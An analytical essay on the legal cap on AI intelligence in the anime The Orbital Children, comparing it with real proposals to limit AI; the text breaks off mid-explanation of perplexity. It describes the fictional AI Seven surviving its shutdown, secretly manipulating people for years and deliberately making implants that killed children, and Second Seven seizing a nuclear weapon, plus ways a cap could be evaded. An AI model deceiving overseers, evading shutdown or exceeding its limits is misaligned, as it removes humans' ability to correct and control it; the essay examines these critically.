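# The legal cap on AI intelligence in Mitsuo Iso's The Orbital Children

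## What is The Orbital Children, and why does its world limit AI?

In *The Orbital Children*, a 2022 science fiction anime, the law requires every artificial intelligence to have devices that keep its intelligence below a set level. A reformed United Nations, UN2.1, introduced this cap after an AI named Seven went out of control in 2034 and its products killed thousands of people. Removing the devices without authorization is a crime.

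Mitsuo Iso wrote and directed the series. Dupree and Thomas (2022), in *The Deep Themes of Orbital Children*, a conversation between two critics at Anime News Network, trace his career as an animator through *Gundam*, Studio Ghibli and *Evangelion* to *Den-noh Coil*, the 2007 series he created about children and technology. He did not direct again until *The Orbital Children*. It opened in Japan as two films, on January 28 and February 11, 2022, and Netflix released it worldwide as six episodes on January 28. Iso started with six hours and cut it to about three, removing events from before the opening accident. The incident that led to the cap happened even earlier, and viewers learn of it only in pieces.

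The story takes place in 2045 on Anshin, a space hotel in low Earth orbit and the first station to let children stay. Japan built it, and Deegle, an American technology company, now runs it. Netflix's *The Orbital Children* page describes a survival story about two children born on the Moon and three from Earth who are stranded after an accident, which fits the first half. Pieces of a comet hit the station, air leaks out, the internet goes down, and the children must find their way to safety with the help of small AI drones. Seven stays mostly in the background until around the midpoint, when the comet turns out to be carrying a copy of it.

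AI is ordinary in this world. One called Twelve runs Anshin, and others steer the comets that companies bring close to Earth to harvest water and carbon. People also rely on AI in legal matters. According to TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue the devices of fiction, the reformed UN dates from the 2020s and had the job of using AI to solve crises such as climate change. UN2.1 presumably chose to cap AI's intelligence rather than ban AI because it depended on AI and could hardly do without it.

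English-language writers have no single name for the devices. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Orbital Children, The* uses "intelligence limiters", while Dupree and Thomas use "cognitive limiters". The phrase "Luna Limit" appears in neither source, nor in the long plot guide at TV Tropes. "Intelligence limiter" is the plainer name because the law restricts intelligence.

### Seven and the incident of 2034

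Seven, an AI on the Moon, was the most intelligent in history. At first it was a great success. It designed technology well beyond what its human creators could have designed, and much of it helped people.

The most important invention in the plot is a brain implant designed by an AI called Seven. Settlers on the Moon had fifteen children, but the low gravity was lethal to growing bodies, and ten died before they were three. The other five survived because the implant regulated their hormones, nervous systems and circulation. Lunar births were banned in 2031, after the birth of the last of the fifteen, a boy named Touya. The implants were supposed to dissolve harmlessly into water and nitrogen around puberty.

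Then, in 2034, Seven's intelligence rose sharply, and it is not clear why. TV Tropes describes the rise as having no apparent reason. Dupree and Jing write in *The Orbital Children Ending Explained* that Seven became superintelligent by sharing its mind with countless parallel versions of itself, as two of the children briefly do in the climax.

Seven went on inventing at great speed, and its newer products killed thousands of people. The story leaves out what the products were and how they killed, and the details are undisclosed within its world too. Dupree and Jing add that the chaos destroyed the Moon colony that housed Seven, which neither the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction nor TV Tropes reports. The discrepancy matters a little, because the obvious lesson of a machine wrecking the colony around it is about the machine, while thousands of deaths from products that somebody manufactured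 and sold also offer a lesson about whoever released them.

The story calls an AI in Seven's condition "Lunatic" and the disaster the Lunatic Seven incident, presumably a deliberate pun, since it happened on the Moon. The word suggests derangement more than rebellion, which fits the plot. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Seven's intelligence had grown beyond what Seven itself could handle. Its trouble is closer to a failure of communication than to malice. Seven cannot put into human language what is important, even where lives are at stake, and tries to understand the world purely as a sequence of causes and effects. Nobody describes it as hating people or wanting to rule them.

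As far as the story explains it, the reasoning behind the cap is that if Seven became dangerous because it became too intelligent, limiting intelligence addresses the cause. UN2.1 feared a repeat and made the limit law. The inference is natural, but it rests on a single AI and on no public account of how the rise in intelligence led to the deaths. Perhaps people rushed out Seven's inventions before anyone understood them. In that case, the remedy might have been to test the inventions properly, and capping the inventor's intelligence would be a blunt way to prevent the harm.

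Humans shut Seven down. Writers on the series describe it as "terminated", "deactivated" or "destroyed", but "destroyed" is too strong because a backup survived.

### The Seven Poem and John Doe

Just before the end, Seven produced a mass of data that people call the Seven Poem. It consists of equations and sentences that almost nobody can follow, and TV Tropes describes it as a set of statistical predictions about the future. Most people in 2045 think it is occult nonsense, but some consult it anyway, using an app that turns it into keywords and probabilities for the near future.

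One passage that people did manage to decipher concerns the size of the human population. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives it as "36.79% of all human beings must be eliminated immediately". On TV Tropes it is milder, a prediction that the population of the Earth would fall by 36.79%, which would prevent overpopulation. An instruction to kill and a forecast of decline are very different things, and a good deal of the plot hangs on the difference, which the ending settles. (The figure is also 1/e, the reciprocal of the base of natural logarithms, written as a percentage. That may or may not be deliberate.)

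John Doe, an international hacker group with masks like those of the real-life group Anonymous, takes the passage as an instruction. The group argues, roughly, that there are too many people, that they are wrecking the environment, and that the collapse will kill everybody if this continues. It believes Seven, which could calculate further ahead than any human, worked out how many people would have to die for the rest to survive. It therefore sees killing 36.79% of humanity, several billion people, as a way to save the species.

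The flaws in this argument are clear without knowing the ending. Morality aside, it holds only if the decipherment and Seven's forecast are both correct and "eliminated" means "killed". Seven was also, by general agreement, malfunctioning when it produced the text.

None of this bothers the members of John Doe, because they regard Seven as close to a god. Dupree and Jing call them "borderline religious", and Dupree and Thomas liken one member to a woman who takes her horoscope as a reason to let things happen. Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo* (2022), a blog review of the fifth episode under its Japanese title, is harsher, finding John Doe's reading of the prophecy indefensible even though the prophecy itself may be mostly true.

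The group also wants the limits on AI removed. This fits its belief that Seven was the best guide humanity ever had, since on that view a law against building anything as intelligent leaves humanity without a guide.

By 2045 John Doe has moved from argument to action, hijacking one of the mining comets and aiming it at the Earth. Nanomachines on the comet's surface form a quantum computer that runs the surviving backup, which the characters call Second Seven. Sources disagree about who planned this. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, John Doe devises the plan and uploads the copy. Dupree and Jing write that Seven had arranged its own restoration years ahead by infiltrating other computer systems, and that John Doe discovered the scheme while decoding the Poem and set out to help.

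If the second version is right, the 2034 shutdown failed, and people who fear highly intelligent AI have a stronger case than the deaths alone would give them. But the children hear most of this from one member of John Doe, and Dupree and Thomas warn that this member is "a single, unreliable source".

### The children and their implants

That member is the station's nurse, who goes by the alias Nasa Houston. She is twenty-one, reads the Seven Poem as a hobby, and hides her allegiance until the fourth episode. Her patients are Touya and a girl named Konoha, both fourteen, the only two of the fifteen Moon-born children still alive. They are on Anshin for physical therapy to prepare their bodies for Earth's gravity.

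Konoha is frail and seems to have accepted that she will die young, but Touya has not. He is a gifted hacker, rude and self-important, and he despises people from Earth, some of whom have said unpleasant things about him online. The three visitors won their trip in a contest. Mina streams everything to her followers, and her younger brother Hiroshi adores both space and Touya. The third, Taiyo, is a junior UN2.1 official, also fourteen, who has come to arrest Touya.

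The reason is that the implants are failing. They have only partly dissolved, and the remains are toxic. They have already killed the other three children who had the implants, all in puberty, and Touya and Konoha are now at that age. Nobody can repair or remove the implants, because Seven designed them and no human understands the technology well enough. The company that made them has gone bankrupt, so the children get no compensation. Touya and Konoha live on Deegle's charity, and Touya has to greet the visitors with a prepared speech about how grateful he is.

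Seven's shutdown, not the cap, put Touya and Konoha in this position, and Seven would be gone even if UN2.1 had never required intelligence limiters. But the cap rules out a replacement. The limited AIs of 2045 can run a space station, but if curing the two children takes an intelligence like Seven's, the law forbids anyone to build one. UN2.1 is in effect asking them to bear a risk of death so that thousands of others don't have to. Many safety rules make this kind of trade, and this one may well be right, but it is a lot to ask of two children, and there is no sign that anyone consulted them.

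Touya has been breaking the law by removing the intelligence limiters from his drone, Dakky. He hopes to make it as intelligent as Seven so that it can work out how to fix the implants. Dupree and Thomas describe this as trying to create a new Lunatic AI. His motive is understandable, since his own life and his best friend's are at stake.

But he wants more than a cure. Dupree and Jing point out that he also fantasizes about turning the same AI on the people of Earth, who he thinks left him and Konoha to die for other people's mistakes. Early on he repeats John Doe's propaganda, including the part about the population. He drops these ideas once he gets to know the visitors, and Lost in Anime describes the later scene in which Nasa gleefully reminds him that he used to share them. At the start of the series, though, he has the best reason of anyone to remove an intelligence limiter, but no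 sensible government would want him to do it.

The implants are awkward evidence for either side. Without them, Touya and Konoha would have died as infants, but three other children died because the implants did not fully dissolve. Everybody took this for a defect until late in the series, when it is revealed that Seven designed them that way so its successor could one day communicate with the children through them. Touya was only about three when Seven was shut down, so Seven had probably planned this while people still trusted it. If the cap had existed ten years earlier, Seven might never have been able to do this. But it might not have been able to design the implants either, in which case all five children would have died before they were three.

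## How does the cap work, and how is it enforced?

The cap is a law that requires AIs to carry intelligence limiters and forbids anyone to remove them without authorization. UN2.1 based it on the principle that humans should control any increase in AI intelligence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the law covers "all AIs", which include both the one that runs a space station and a boy's pet drone. It also applies off Earth, since UN2.1 evidently thinks it can arrest people on Anshin, a private hotel in orbit.

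There are 26 limiters, but it is unclear whether every AI has all of them or whether 26 is the number of types. They can be removed separately. Touya has disabled at least one of Dakky's when the series begins, and a later scene centers on the removal of a drone's last one. An official can therefore let an AI become more intelligent in steps, which makes the cap closer in practice to a licensing system than to a flat ban. Piedra (2022), in *Anime Review*, describes Taiyo using his UN clearance to grant the children's drones levels of access as the crisis gets worse.

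The story doesn't explain what any of the limiters does. One might slow an AI down, shrink its memory, stop it from rewriting itself or keep it away from certain subjects, and these would make for very different laws. The story also doesn't explain how UN2.1 measures intelligence or where it draws the line. Twelve, the general-purpose quantum AI that runs the Anshin hotel, is legal, and Seven, which designed brain implants that no human can repair, would not be, so the line presumably lies somewhere in the wide gap between them.

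Viewers also don't learn what the penalty is, who besides Taiyo can authorize a removal, or whether UN2.1 has to obey its own rule. The last omission is the most serious, because UN2.1 relies on AI for its own work and, according to TV Tropes, has a nuclear arsenal. If it exempts itself, a nuclear-armed regulator can use AI without the cap it imposes on everyone else.

An AI designed the limiters. It cannot have had a limiter when it started, because none existed yet. If it was below the permitted level anyway, a weaker machine designed the restraints for stronger ones. Otherwise, UN2.1 relied on the kind of machine it was about to outlaw. Neither possibility is absurd, but both are hard to reconcile with the principle that humans should be in control. The implants show the danger, since nobody noticed for years why Seven had really built them. If human engineers can't check the limiters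 any better than they could check the implants, they have only an AI's assurance that AI is under control. Nothing in the plot suggests that the limiters have a hidden purpose, though, and Iso may have included the detail only to show how much this society leaves to machines.

### Taiyo's mission

Taiyo comes aboard as a contest winner, but he is actually a temporary worker for UN2.1 and a white-hat hacker who patrols for illegal activity with his drone, Bright. He describes himself as a black-and-white person. According to Lost in Anime, he regards Seven as a rogue AI that humans had to shut down, and he blames it for Touya's suffering. Touya thinks that Seven gave him his life and that people on Earth took away his future by shutting it down.

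Accounts of the mission differ slightly. In a review of the first two episodes, Lost in Anime calls Taiyo a "narc" whom the UN sent to look for violations in general. Piedra says he was sent to find out why Dakky's limiter is off. If Piedra is right, UN2.1 somehow learned that one small drone on an orbiting station had a disabled limiter. Limiters may report tampering, or Touya may have given himself away, since he has 100 million followers and a second, secret account for his more subversive opinions. Either way, it made sense for Taiyo to go undercover, because the station's mayor is Touya's uncle.

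Taiyo tells Touya that he is under arrest for making an AI too intelligent and has the right to remain silent. He adds a right to what TV Tropes spells "an AI council", presumably meaning counsel, as in a lawyer. The AI lawyer would presumably have limiters of its own. The case never gets that far. The comet fragments hit while the two boys are scuffling over whose robot is better, and after that they have to keep each other alive. Touya knows the station best and becomes the group's leader. Taiyo, the only enforcement officer within reach, accepts this and now depends on him.

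The cap must depend more on people not wanting to break it than on arrests. If a fourteen-year-old can disable a limiter on his pet drone, many other good hackers can too, and UN2.1 can't assign an agent to watch each of them. Dupree and Thomas say that people on Earth consider it "extremely taboo" to push an AI past its limiters, because they fear another Lunatic AI. That taboo probably prevents more violations than Taiyo could. It has little effect on Touya, though, because he owes his life to the AI they fear.

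### The attack ship and the missile

UN2.1 also forbids a particular circuit pattern associated with Seven, probably because of the way this world mines comets. A probe sprays a comet with micromachines, which copy themselves and link up into a thin film of computers and engines that steers the comet. Companies are therefore already growing computers in space, with nobody there to check whether each new piece has a limiter. A ban on a pattern is easier to enforce because the pattern is visible from outside and nobody has to measure the AI's intelligence. The children notice the pattern on the hull of Anshin during a spacewalk in the third episode. However, the ban would miss an equally intelligent AI with a different layout.

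The comet fragments carry these micromachines to Anshin, where they start to spread. The station has been leaking air, and the people on board hear that a UN2.1 rescue ship is on its way, but it is actually an attack vessel. According to TV Tropes, UN2.1 sent it to contain the micromachines because they match the forbidden pattern. Containing them was a reasonable aim, given what had happened with the last AI of that pattern, but calling the ship a rescue ship is much harder to defend. People who are running out of air make decisions based on when they expect help, and the next crew would be foolish to rely on such a promise from UN2.1.

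Then UN2.1 fires a nuclear weapon at the comet. The explosion would also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can knock out electronics, and this threatens both the station and UN2.1's own ship. Lost in Anime thinks that the strike would have ended all hope of saving anyone on Anshin. It never happens, because the AI on the comet hacks the weapon and disarms it. (Lost in Anime credits Nasa with stopping it, but TV Tropes credits Second Seven, which fits better with how the AI behaves elsewhere.)

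It may not have been the first strike. By Piedra's account, UN2.1 had already blown up the approaching comet with a nuclear weapon before the accident. The pulse cut off the station's communications, which came back just before the fragments hit. Lost in Anime also blames the debris on a nuclear explosion, and adds that somebody had been towing the comet to Earth illegally. TV Tropes says instead that the Earth's gravity pulled the comet apart. Both could be true, as a damaged comet would break up more easily. If Piedra is right, UN2.1 caused the disaster that nearly killed the children and still failed to stop the comet, a large piece of which came around again with Second Seven on it.

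Lost in Anime calls UN2.1 a "heartless, anti-science global authority". "Heartless" is fair enough given the attack ship, but "anti-science" seems wrong, or at least exaggerated, for a body that uses AI itself and lets an AI run a space station full of tourists. The missile isn't only about the cap. Any government would want to destroy a comet on course for the Earth, whether or not the computer steering it was legal, and weighing a few people on a station against possibly billions on the ground would be horrible under any law. The attack ship is better evidence of how far UN2.1 will go to enforce the cap, because it came to Anshin over a forbidden circuit.

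### Five AIs under the cap

Five AIs in the story stand in different relations to the law.

| AI | Position under the cap | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve | Legal; runs Anshin | Micromachines overwhelm it, and it merges with Second Seven |
| Bright | Legal; Taiyo's drone | Taiyo merges it with Dakky |
| Dakky | Illegal; Touya tampered with its limiters | The accident interrupts the arrest, and it helps to restart Twelve |
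| Dark-Bright | A merger of Bright and Dakky that Taiyo permits | It clears the micromachines from the station |
| Second Seven | Outside the law altogether | It disarms the nuclear weapon |

The first four meet in the fourth episode. Twelve, the legal AI, has been down since the accident, and only it can open the bulkhead that separates the children from the control room. Touya hacks into the station's systems and restarts them one by one, and then he and Dakky, the illegal AI, restart Twelve. Twelve opens the bulkhead and Mina rushes through. But the micromachines begin to take over Twelve, the bulkhead closes, and Mina is trapped with little oxygen.

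Taiyo then agrees to let Dakky's limiters come off, but only if the two drones merge. Touya had presumably not managed to remove them all, or Taiyo's permission would have been unnecessary. The condition makes sense because half of the merged machine is Taiyo's own drone, Bright, which he probably trusts to keep Dakky in check. The merged drone, Dark-Bright, destroys the micromachines on the hull and those that have got inside. Twelve reopens the bulkhead, which frees Mina, and dies. Some of Twelve evidently survives, since it later turns up inside Second Seven, translating that AI's thoughts into words that humans can roughly follow.

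Iso doesn't present any of this as a critique of a regulation, and the weaknesses that follow are inferences from the plot.

Even if limiters hold every AI at or below some level, two AIs joined together might exceed it, and a thousand might do so more easily. Dark-Bright is poor evidence for this, because Taiyo lifted limiters at the same time as the merger and nobody can tell how much of its ability came from merging. Seven may be a better example. TV Tropes describes its way of thinking as sharing thoughts with "countless adjacent selves". Nobody has established why its intelligence rose in 2034, but if this was the reason, then combination caused the incident that the cap is supposed to keep from happening again. UN2.1 could treat a merged AI as a new AI that needs limiters like any other, and Dark-Bright does still have one left after the merger, but this works only if somebody knows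 that a merger has happened. Two drones can merge during an emergency, as Dark-Bright's did, when the only inspector nearby was the one who had suggested it.

The cap also leaves every law-abiding AI weaker than an illegal one. Twelve has little chance against the micromachines, and UN2.1's missile does no better against Second Seven. The legal AIs also struggle to explain their opponent. When another AI tells the children that the implants connect them to Second Seven, it begins, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes it, "I don't quite understand it, but ...". A few AIs could be kept without limiters for defense, but each could become as dangerous as Seven.

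A less drastic remedy is to lift limiters in an emergency, which is roughly what saves Mina. Piedra complains that Taiyo, who has the authority to do this, is fourteen and only a part-time member of the UN, and that his clearance solves problems at suspiciously convenient moments. This is a fair criticism of the writing, and it would be a stronger criticism of a real regulator. If a temporary worker can authorize a more intelligent AI on the spot, anyone who can trick, bribe or threaten such a worker can get one too. Taiyo uses the power well because he happens to be conscientious, but no superior seems to review what he does.

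Second Seven also shows why a single measure of intelligence would be of little use to a regulator. It can take control of a nuclear weapon in flight, but it has learned only from the sources that John Doe selected for it. Dupree and Thomas point out that the group gave it no frame of reference for individual humans as opposed to humanity as a whole. In Lost in Anime's account, it puts humanity first and sees no conflict in eliminating more than a third of all people. It would score far too high on a test of hacking but might score very low on a test of understanding people, and this combination makes it so dangerous. A limiter that lowered all its abilities would make it worse at hacking but would not improve its understanding of people.

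Once an illegal AI this capable exists, limiters are no use against it, and UN2.1 can only fall back on force, which fails because the AI can already disarm the weapon. So the cap depends on catching offenders early. UN2.1 may have done that quite well for a while, since there is no mention of another Lunatic AI in the eleven years after 2034. But in 2045 its agent is watching a boy with a pet drone while John Doe takes over a comet, and a member of John Doe is working as a nurse on the boy's station. UN2.1 should have been watching the comets even if no AI had ever gone wrong, because they carry computers that copy themselves and engines that can push them toward the Earth.

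## What does the story suggest about limiting AI?

After Second Seven disarms the missile, the people on Anshin can no longer hope that someone else will destroy the comet, so they decide to talk to it. Nasa, now openly a member of John Doe, pulls a 3D-printed gun, beats back Dark-Bright and wrecks the antenna they planned to use. Taiyo then gives Dark-Bright permission to remove its last limiter, even though he came to the station to arrest a boy for doing something similar to a less capable pet drone.

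Dark-Bright traps Nasa in a compartment. She opens the airlock and dies, believing that the Seven Poem predicted her sacrifice. (The gun was fake, and according to TV Tropes, the performance was meant to discourage the children from fighting back.) Dark-Bright then uses Konoha's implant as a link to Second Seven.

Konoha realizes that Second Seven still knows only what John Doe has let it know, and she compares it to a child. The group argues about whether to connect it to the whole internet, which would show it the worst of humanity along with the best, and decides to go ahead. Second Seven becomes more curious and turns the comet off its collision course.

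Then Konoha's heart stops. Touya links his implant to hers and makes contact with Second Seven, with what is left of Twelve translating. He begs for a way to save her. According to Lost in Anime's account of the finale, the reply is "it's not important". He has to expand his own mind, with Twelve's help, to look for an answer. He also has to talk Konoha into living, because she believes she is destined to merge with Second Seven. Her heart restarts. Everyone escapes in an observation module while Dark-Bright docks the falling station to the comet, and both burn up in the atmosphere.

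Six months later, the Earth is about one degree cooler because of what the comet left in the air. Mina's livestream of the ordeal has inspired people, mainly the young, to move into space. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, an estimated 36.79% of the population will emigrate within fifty years, so the number in the Seven Poem referred to departures, not deaths. Touya's and Konoha's implants have finally dissolved, and the two are producing new ones for children who grow up in space. A new UN3.0, headquartered in Tallinn, Estonia, has repealed the limiter laws. It is unclear what, if anything, replaces them.

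### The argument against the cap

Nobody on Anshin makes a speech for repeal, but the plot implies an argument that goes something like this:

1. AIs with limiters could not solve the crisis.
2. Second Seven was dangerous because its knowledge was narrow, not because it was too intelligent.
3. Wider knowledge made it value individual people.
4. So limits on AI can create the danger they are meant to prevent.

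The limited AIs did badly. The micromachines overwhelmed Twelve, and nobody reached Second Seven until Dark-Bright's last limiter came off. Defenders of the cap will reply that there would have been no crisis if John Doe had obeyed the law, but that is little comfort because John Doe was never going to obey it.

The better reply is that Taiyo had the authority to lift the limiter, so what he did for Dark-Bright was legal. At most, the rescue shows that a cap needs emergency exceptions, which this one had. The last limiter may also have mattered only because Nasa had destroyed the antenna. With the antenna intact, the group might have reached Second Seven by ordinary means.

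Medicine better supports the claim that limited AI isn't enough. The solution to the failing implants came only through contact with Second Seven. Seven caused the fault, but it did not cause the Moon's low gravity, which the new implants also deal with. If the cap had worked perfectly and there had been no Second Seven, Touya and Konoha would probably have died, and children still couldn't grow up safely in space.

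### Two kinds of limit

Second Seven was dangerous partly because its knowledge was narrow and partly because it was skilled at hacking. An AI that had read the same material but was only as intelligent as a pet drone would have held the same odd beliefs without being able to do harm. Removing either Second Seven's ignorance or its hacking skill would have reduced the threat.

The original Seven is a problem for this part of the argument, because its products killed thousands even though John Doe played no part in its education. The best reply is that Seven's knowledge may have been narrow too. Lost in Anime's review of the fifth episode says that the first Seven was also "kept in a cradle", the story's image for a place that protects and confines. If so, ignorance might explain both disasters. But it isn't clear what anyone kept from Seven, and an AI that invented so much for so many purposes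 can't have been ignorant of very much.

A bigger problem with the conclusion is that it uses "limits" in two senses. UN2.1 limits how intelligent an AI can be, but as far as anyone explains the law, it doesn't restrict what an AI may read. John Doe, the group that wants AI freed from its limits, restricted what Second Seven could learn. The cap's opponents were therefore responsible for the narrow education that nearly killed billions of people, and it is a mistake to blame the cap for it. The plot does suggest that restricting an AI's information can be dangerous, especially when fanatics choose the information. UN2.1 could accept that and still keep all 26 of its limiters.

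The story suggests that an AI doesn't have to be very intelligent to be considerate. Twelve has limiters, yet it reopens the bulkhead to free a trapped girl just before it dies. Second Seven is far more intelligent, but two children have to explain to it why a girl's life matters. An opponent of the cap can reasonably argue that the two kinds of limit are hard to separate in general, because an AI that is kept simple will understand less of what it reads, however much information it has. That argument doesn't fit these two characters.

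### Does knowing more make an AI care more?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason for doubt in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at working out how to achieve one's goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it read the whole internet, it would learn that people love their children and are afraid to die. This would help it predict how people would react if it tried to take their metal, but it would not give it a reason to want fewer paperclips.

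The best defense of the story is that Second Seven, unlike a paperclip maker, already wants to save humanity. An AI with that goal could easily change its plans when it learns more, for example that people would leave the Earth voluntarily if someone made leaving attractive. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and it doesn't rule this out.

But on this reading, information from the internet corrected the AI's plan without changing its values. The credit belongs to whoever gave the original Seven its concern for humanity. An AI with a worse goal would use the same information to pursue it more effectively.

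Critics also disagree about whether Second Seven's values changed at all. According to TV Tropes, it learns to consider individual humans as well as humanity. In Lost in Anime's reading, it came to acknowledge the difference between the two, but the idea remained "fundamentally alien to it". The order of events supports this second reading, because Second Seven dismisses Konoha's life as unimportant after it has seen the internet and agreed to spare the Earth. Apparently, it can spare humanity without caring much about individual people.

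Dupree and Jing credit the rescue to the children's "teaching the AI empathy" when their minds join with it. If they are right, the rescue depended at least partly on personal contact, and few AIs will ever meet children with implants built for this. Humans in the story don't become kinder just by having access to information, either. The members of John Doe have always had the internet, and they still want to drop a comet on Earth. Touya had the internet too, and he repeated their propaganda until he met three people from Earth.

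The series also uses the idea of a "frame", roughly what a mind takes into account, which Lost in Anime considers a key to the whole story. The word recalls the frame problem in AI research, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A machine that reasons by logic needs facts about what an action changes and about everything it leaves unchanged, and nobody can list all of those. Philosophers later widened this into the question of how any mind picks out what is relevant. For example, a robot moving a cup can't stop to work out whether this will affect the price of rice.

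Every mind therefore has to leave most of the world out of its calculations, and Second Seven leaves out individuals. More facts won't necessarily fix this, since an AI could know everything about Konoha and still leave her out. Lost in Anime uses "frame" in a more social sense, to mean the circle of people who matter to someone, and places Touya and Konoha inside Second Seven's frame because Seven made their implants. That makes the reply about Konoha even less encouraging.

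### Raising an AI on the internet

Dupree and Thomas like the ending but doubt that it would work in reality. They expect that the AI would "just become incredibly racist like the Microsoft bot", meaning Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline within a day in 2016 after Twitter users got it to post abuse. Tay is a slightly awkward example because a small group of hostile people supplied much of what it repeated, which is closer to what John Doe did than to what Konoha proposes. Their other point is harder to answer. People who spend a lot of time on the internet dominate it, so an AI that reads all of it still won't have encountered everyone's views.

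Most critics take the scene to be about children as much as AI. /Film's *The Orbital Children Is A Complex, Thrilling Sci-Fi Adventure About Technology* reads it as a defense of the unfiltered internet and quotes the key question about a child who sees only what suits its parents' biases: "will they grow up to be a good person?" According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the series also gives a firm "No" to the question of whether adults should filter children's education. A blog review, Ogiue Maniax's *Not a Circle, but a Sphere of ’Em*, is more hesitant. The reviewer admits to feeling the fear that makes adults shield the young, but concludes that nobody can really control how children think, so it is better to help them learn.

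This is mostly sensible advice about fourteen-year-olds, but it has some gaps as advice about AI. In Lost in Anime's version, a good parent shows the child the real world and trusts earlier lessons to guide it, but Second Seven's earlier lessons came from terrorists. Parents also give children freedom gradually, and a child who turns out badly usually can't do as much damage as an AI that can steer a comet. A few people on a space station gambled on behalf of everyone on Earth when they connected Second Seven to everything at once. That was probably the right choice when the alternative seemed to be several billion deaths, but it would be a terrible way to handle AI routinely.

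The comparison with children should bother UN2.1. An intelligence limiter is more like something given to a child to stop it from becoming too clever than like a filter on the family computer, and no decent parent would give a child such a thing. If AIs have interests, as Twelve and Dark-Bright may, then the cap wrongs them even if it keeps humans safe. The cap's defenders would have to argue that the danger is large enough to justify this, or that AIs aren't enough like children.

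### Seven's plan

In the last minutes the children begin to suspect that the original Seven arranged everything. According to Dupree and Jing, Seven set up the faulty implants, Nasa's betrayal and John Doe years in advance, so that Mina would broadcast the crisis, become hugely popular and encourage people to settle in space. TV Tropes adds that the comet was too small to kill a third of humanity anyway. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction states that Seven "had clearly planned all this", while Dupree and Thomas say only that it might have.

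This twist makes the ending happier and the case for the cap much stronger. If it is true, an AI that humans thought they had shut down spent eleven years manipulating terrorists, governments and sick children without anyone's knowledge or consent. Three of the children died from implants it had deliberately made faulty. UN2.1 feared an AI that humans couldn't control, and Seven was less controllable than UN2.1 knew.

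An opponent of the cap can point to the results. The Earth is cooler, people are moving into space, and the comet didn't kill a third of humanity. If Seven intended this outcome, a cap in force before 2034 would have prevented much good. But people could judge Seven's intentions only after the plan had worked. Until then, they had a document that seemed to call for billions of deaths, which a malicious AI could also have left them. The result also doesn't excuse the method if the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is right that the series answers "No" to whether the greater good can justify terrible deeds.

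The plan is also hard to reconcile with the lesson about the internet. If the comet was never going to kill a third of humanity, Second Seven's change of heart saved far fewer people than the children believed. The two are compatible if Second Seven meant to kill people and the original Seven foresaw that the children would change its mind. But then Seven risked an enormous number of lives on a forecast, and it cannot predict everything. According to TV Tropes, Konoha chooses to live when she realizes this.

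Second Seven probably survives as well. Lost in Anime believes that it sacrificed itself, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says it lives on with an intelligence an order of magnitude beyond the original's, and the children later receive a message calling them into deep space. If so, UN3.0 has given up its limiters while the most intelligent AI ever is at large. UN3.0 may reason that limiters are useless against Second Seven, but they could still restrain the next AI, which might have no interest in saving anybody. UN3.0 seems to have repealed the cap because one AI turned out well, which is as weak a basis as the single failure that led UN2.1 to impose it.

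### Iso's bright future

Iso did not set out to write a policy argument. In his first version of the plot, the comet hit the Earth and only fifty children on a school trip to a space station survived. He came to see this as a twentieth-century story. In 2022 he told the Japanese news site Gigazine that there had been plenty of dystopias already and that he wanted to show a bright future. In a Netflix interview quoted by We Got This Covered, he called science fiction "basically about predicting the future" but added that aiming only for reality gets a bit boring. He expects children to use AI in ways that confound adults, much as Touya does with his drone.

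Lost in Anime reports another remark by Iso, that fiction was a cradle protecting him from his own negativity about the world. It interprets the series as a few hours of hope more than a path he expects anyone to follow. That seems right, and it limits how much the ending can show about AI, because Second Seven learns to spare people in a story whose author wanted things to turn out well. Iso also cut several important scenes from the end to save time, so he may have had more to say about the repeal than the series shows.

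Cormack's survey of AI in anime, *Not Every Artificial Intelligence is Out To Kill You*, places the series in a tradition that is often more upbeat than Hollywood's stories about murderous machines. But it also compares the series to Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, neither of which is very reassuring about what happens to people when a far greater intelligence takes an interest in them.

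The ending still allows for some protection. Touya leaves space, which was his cradle, and Konoha leaves what she calls the cradle of fate. Taiyo spent most of the story enforcing the cap, then lifted the last limiter himself. He says he will stay on Earth to look after the cradle for those who still need one.

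## How does the fictional cap compare with limits proposed for real AI?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Their proposal, made almost five years after the series came out, sounds rather like its law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want to halt work on superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose models take a very large amount of computation to train. There is no evidence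 that the anime influenced any of the three.

| Design | Measure | Where the limit applies | Enforcer | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story's cap | Intelligence, by an unknown test | AIs that already exist | UN2.1 | An official's permission, and later repeal |
| OpenAI's proposal | Perplexity and other measurements | New models | Nobody named | Proof of adequate safeguards |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Computation used in training | Training runs | A coalition led by the US and China | A long record of solving safety problems |
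| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | No ceiling, only duties above a threshold | The European Commission | A successful challenge to a model's classification |

### OpenAI's proposal and perplexity

Altman and Brockman want the limits to change over time, and they want labs to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But Altman and Brockman name no first limit, inspector or penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows their title, thinks this amounts to no limits. That judgment is harsh on the principles but fair to the current proposal, which sets no number that a lab could exceed.

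They do suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads a text and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity summarizes how much probability it gave to the tokens that really came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

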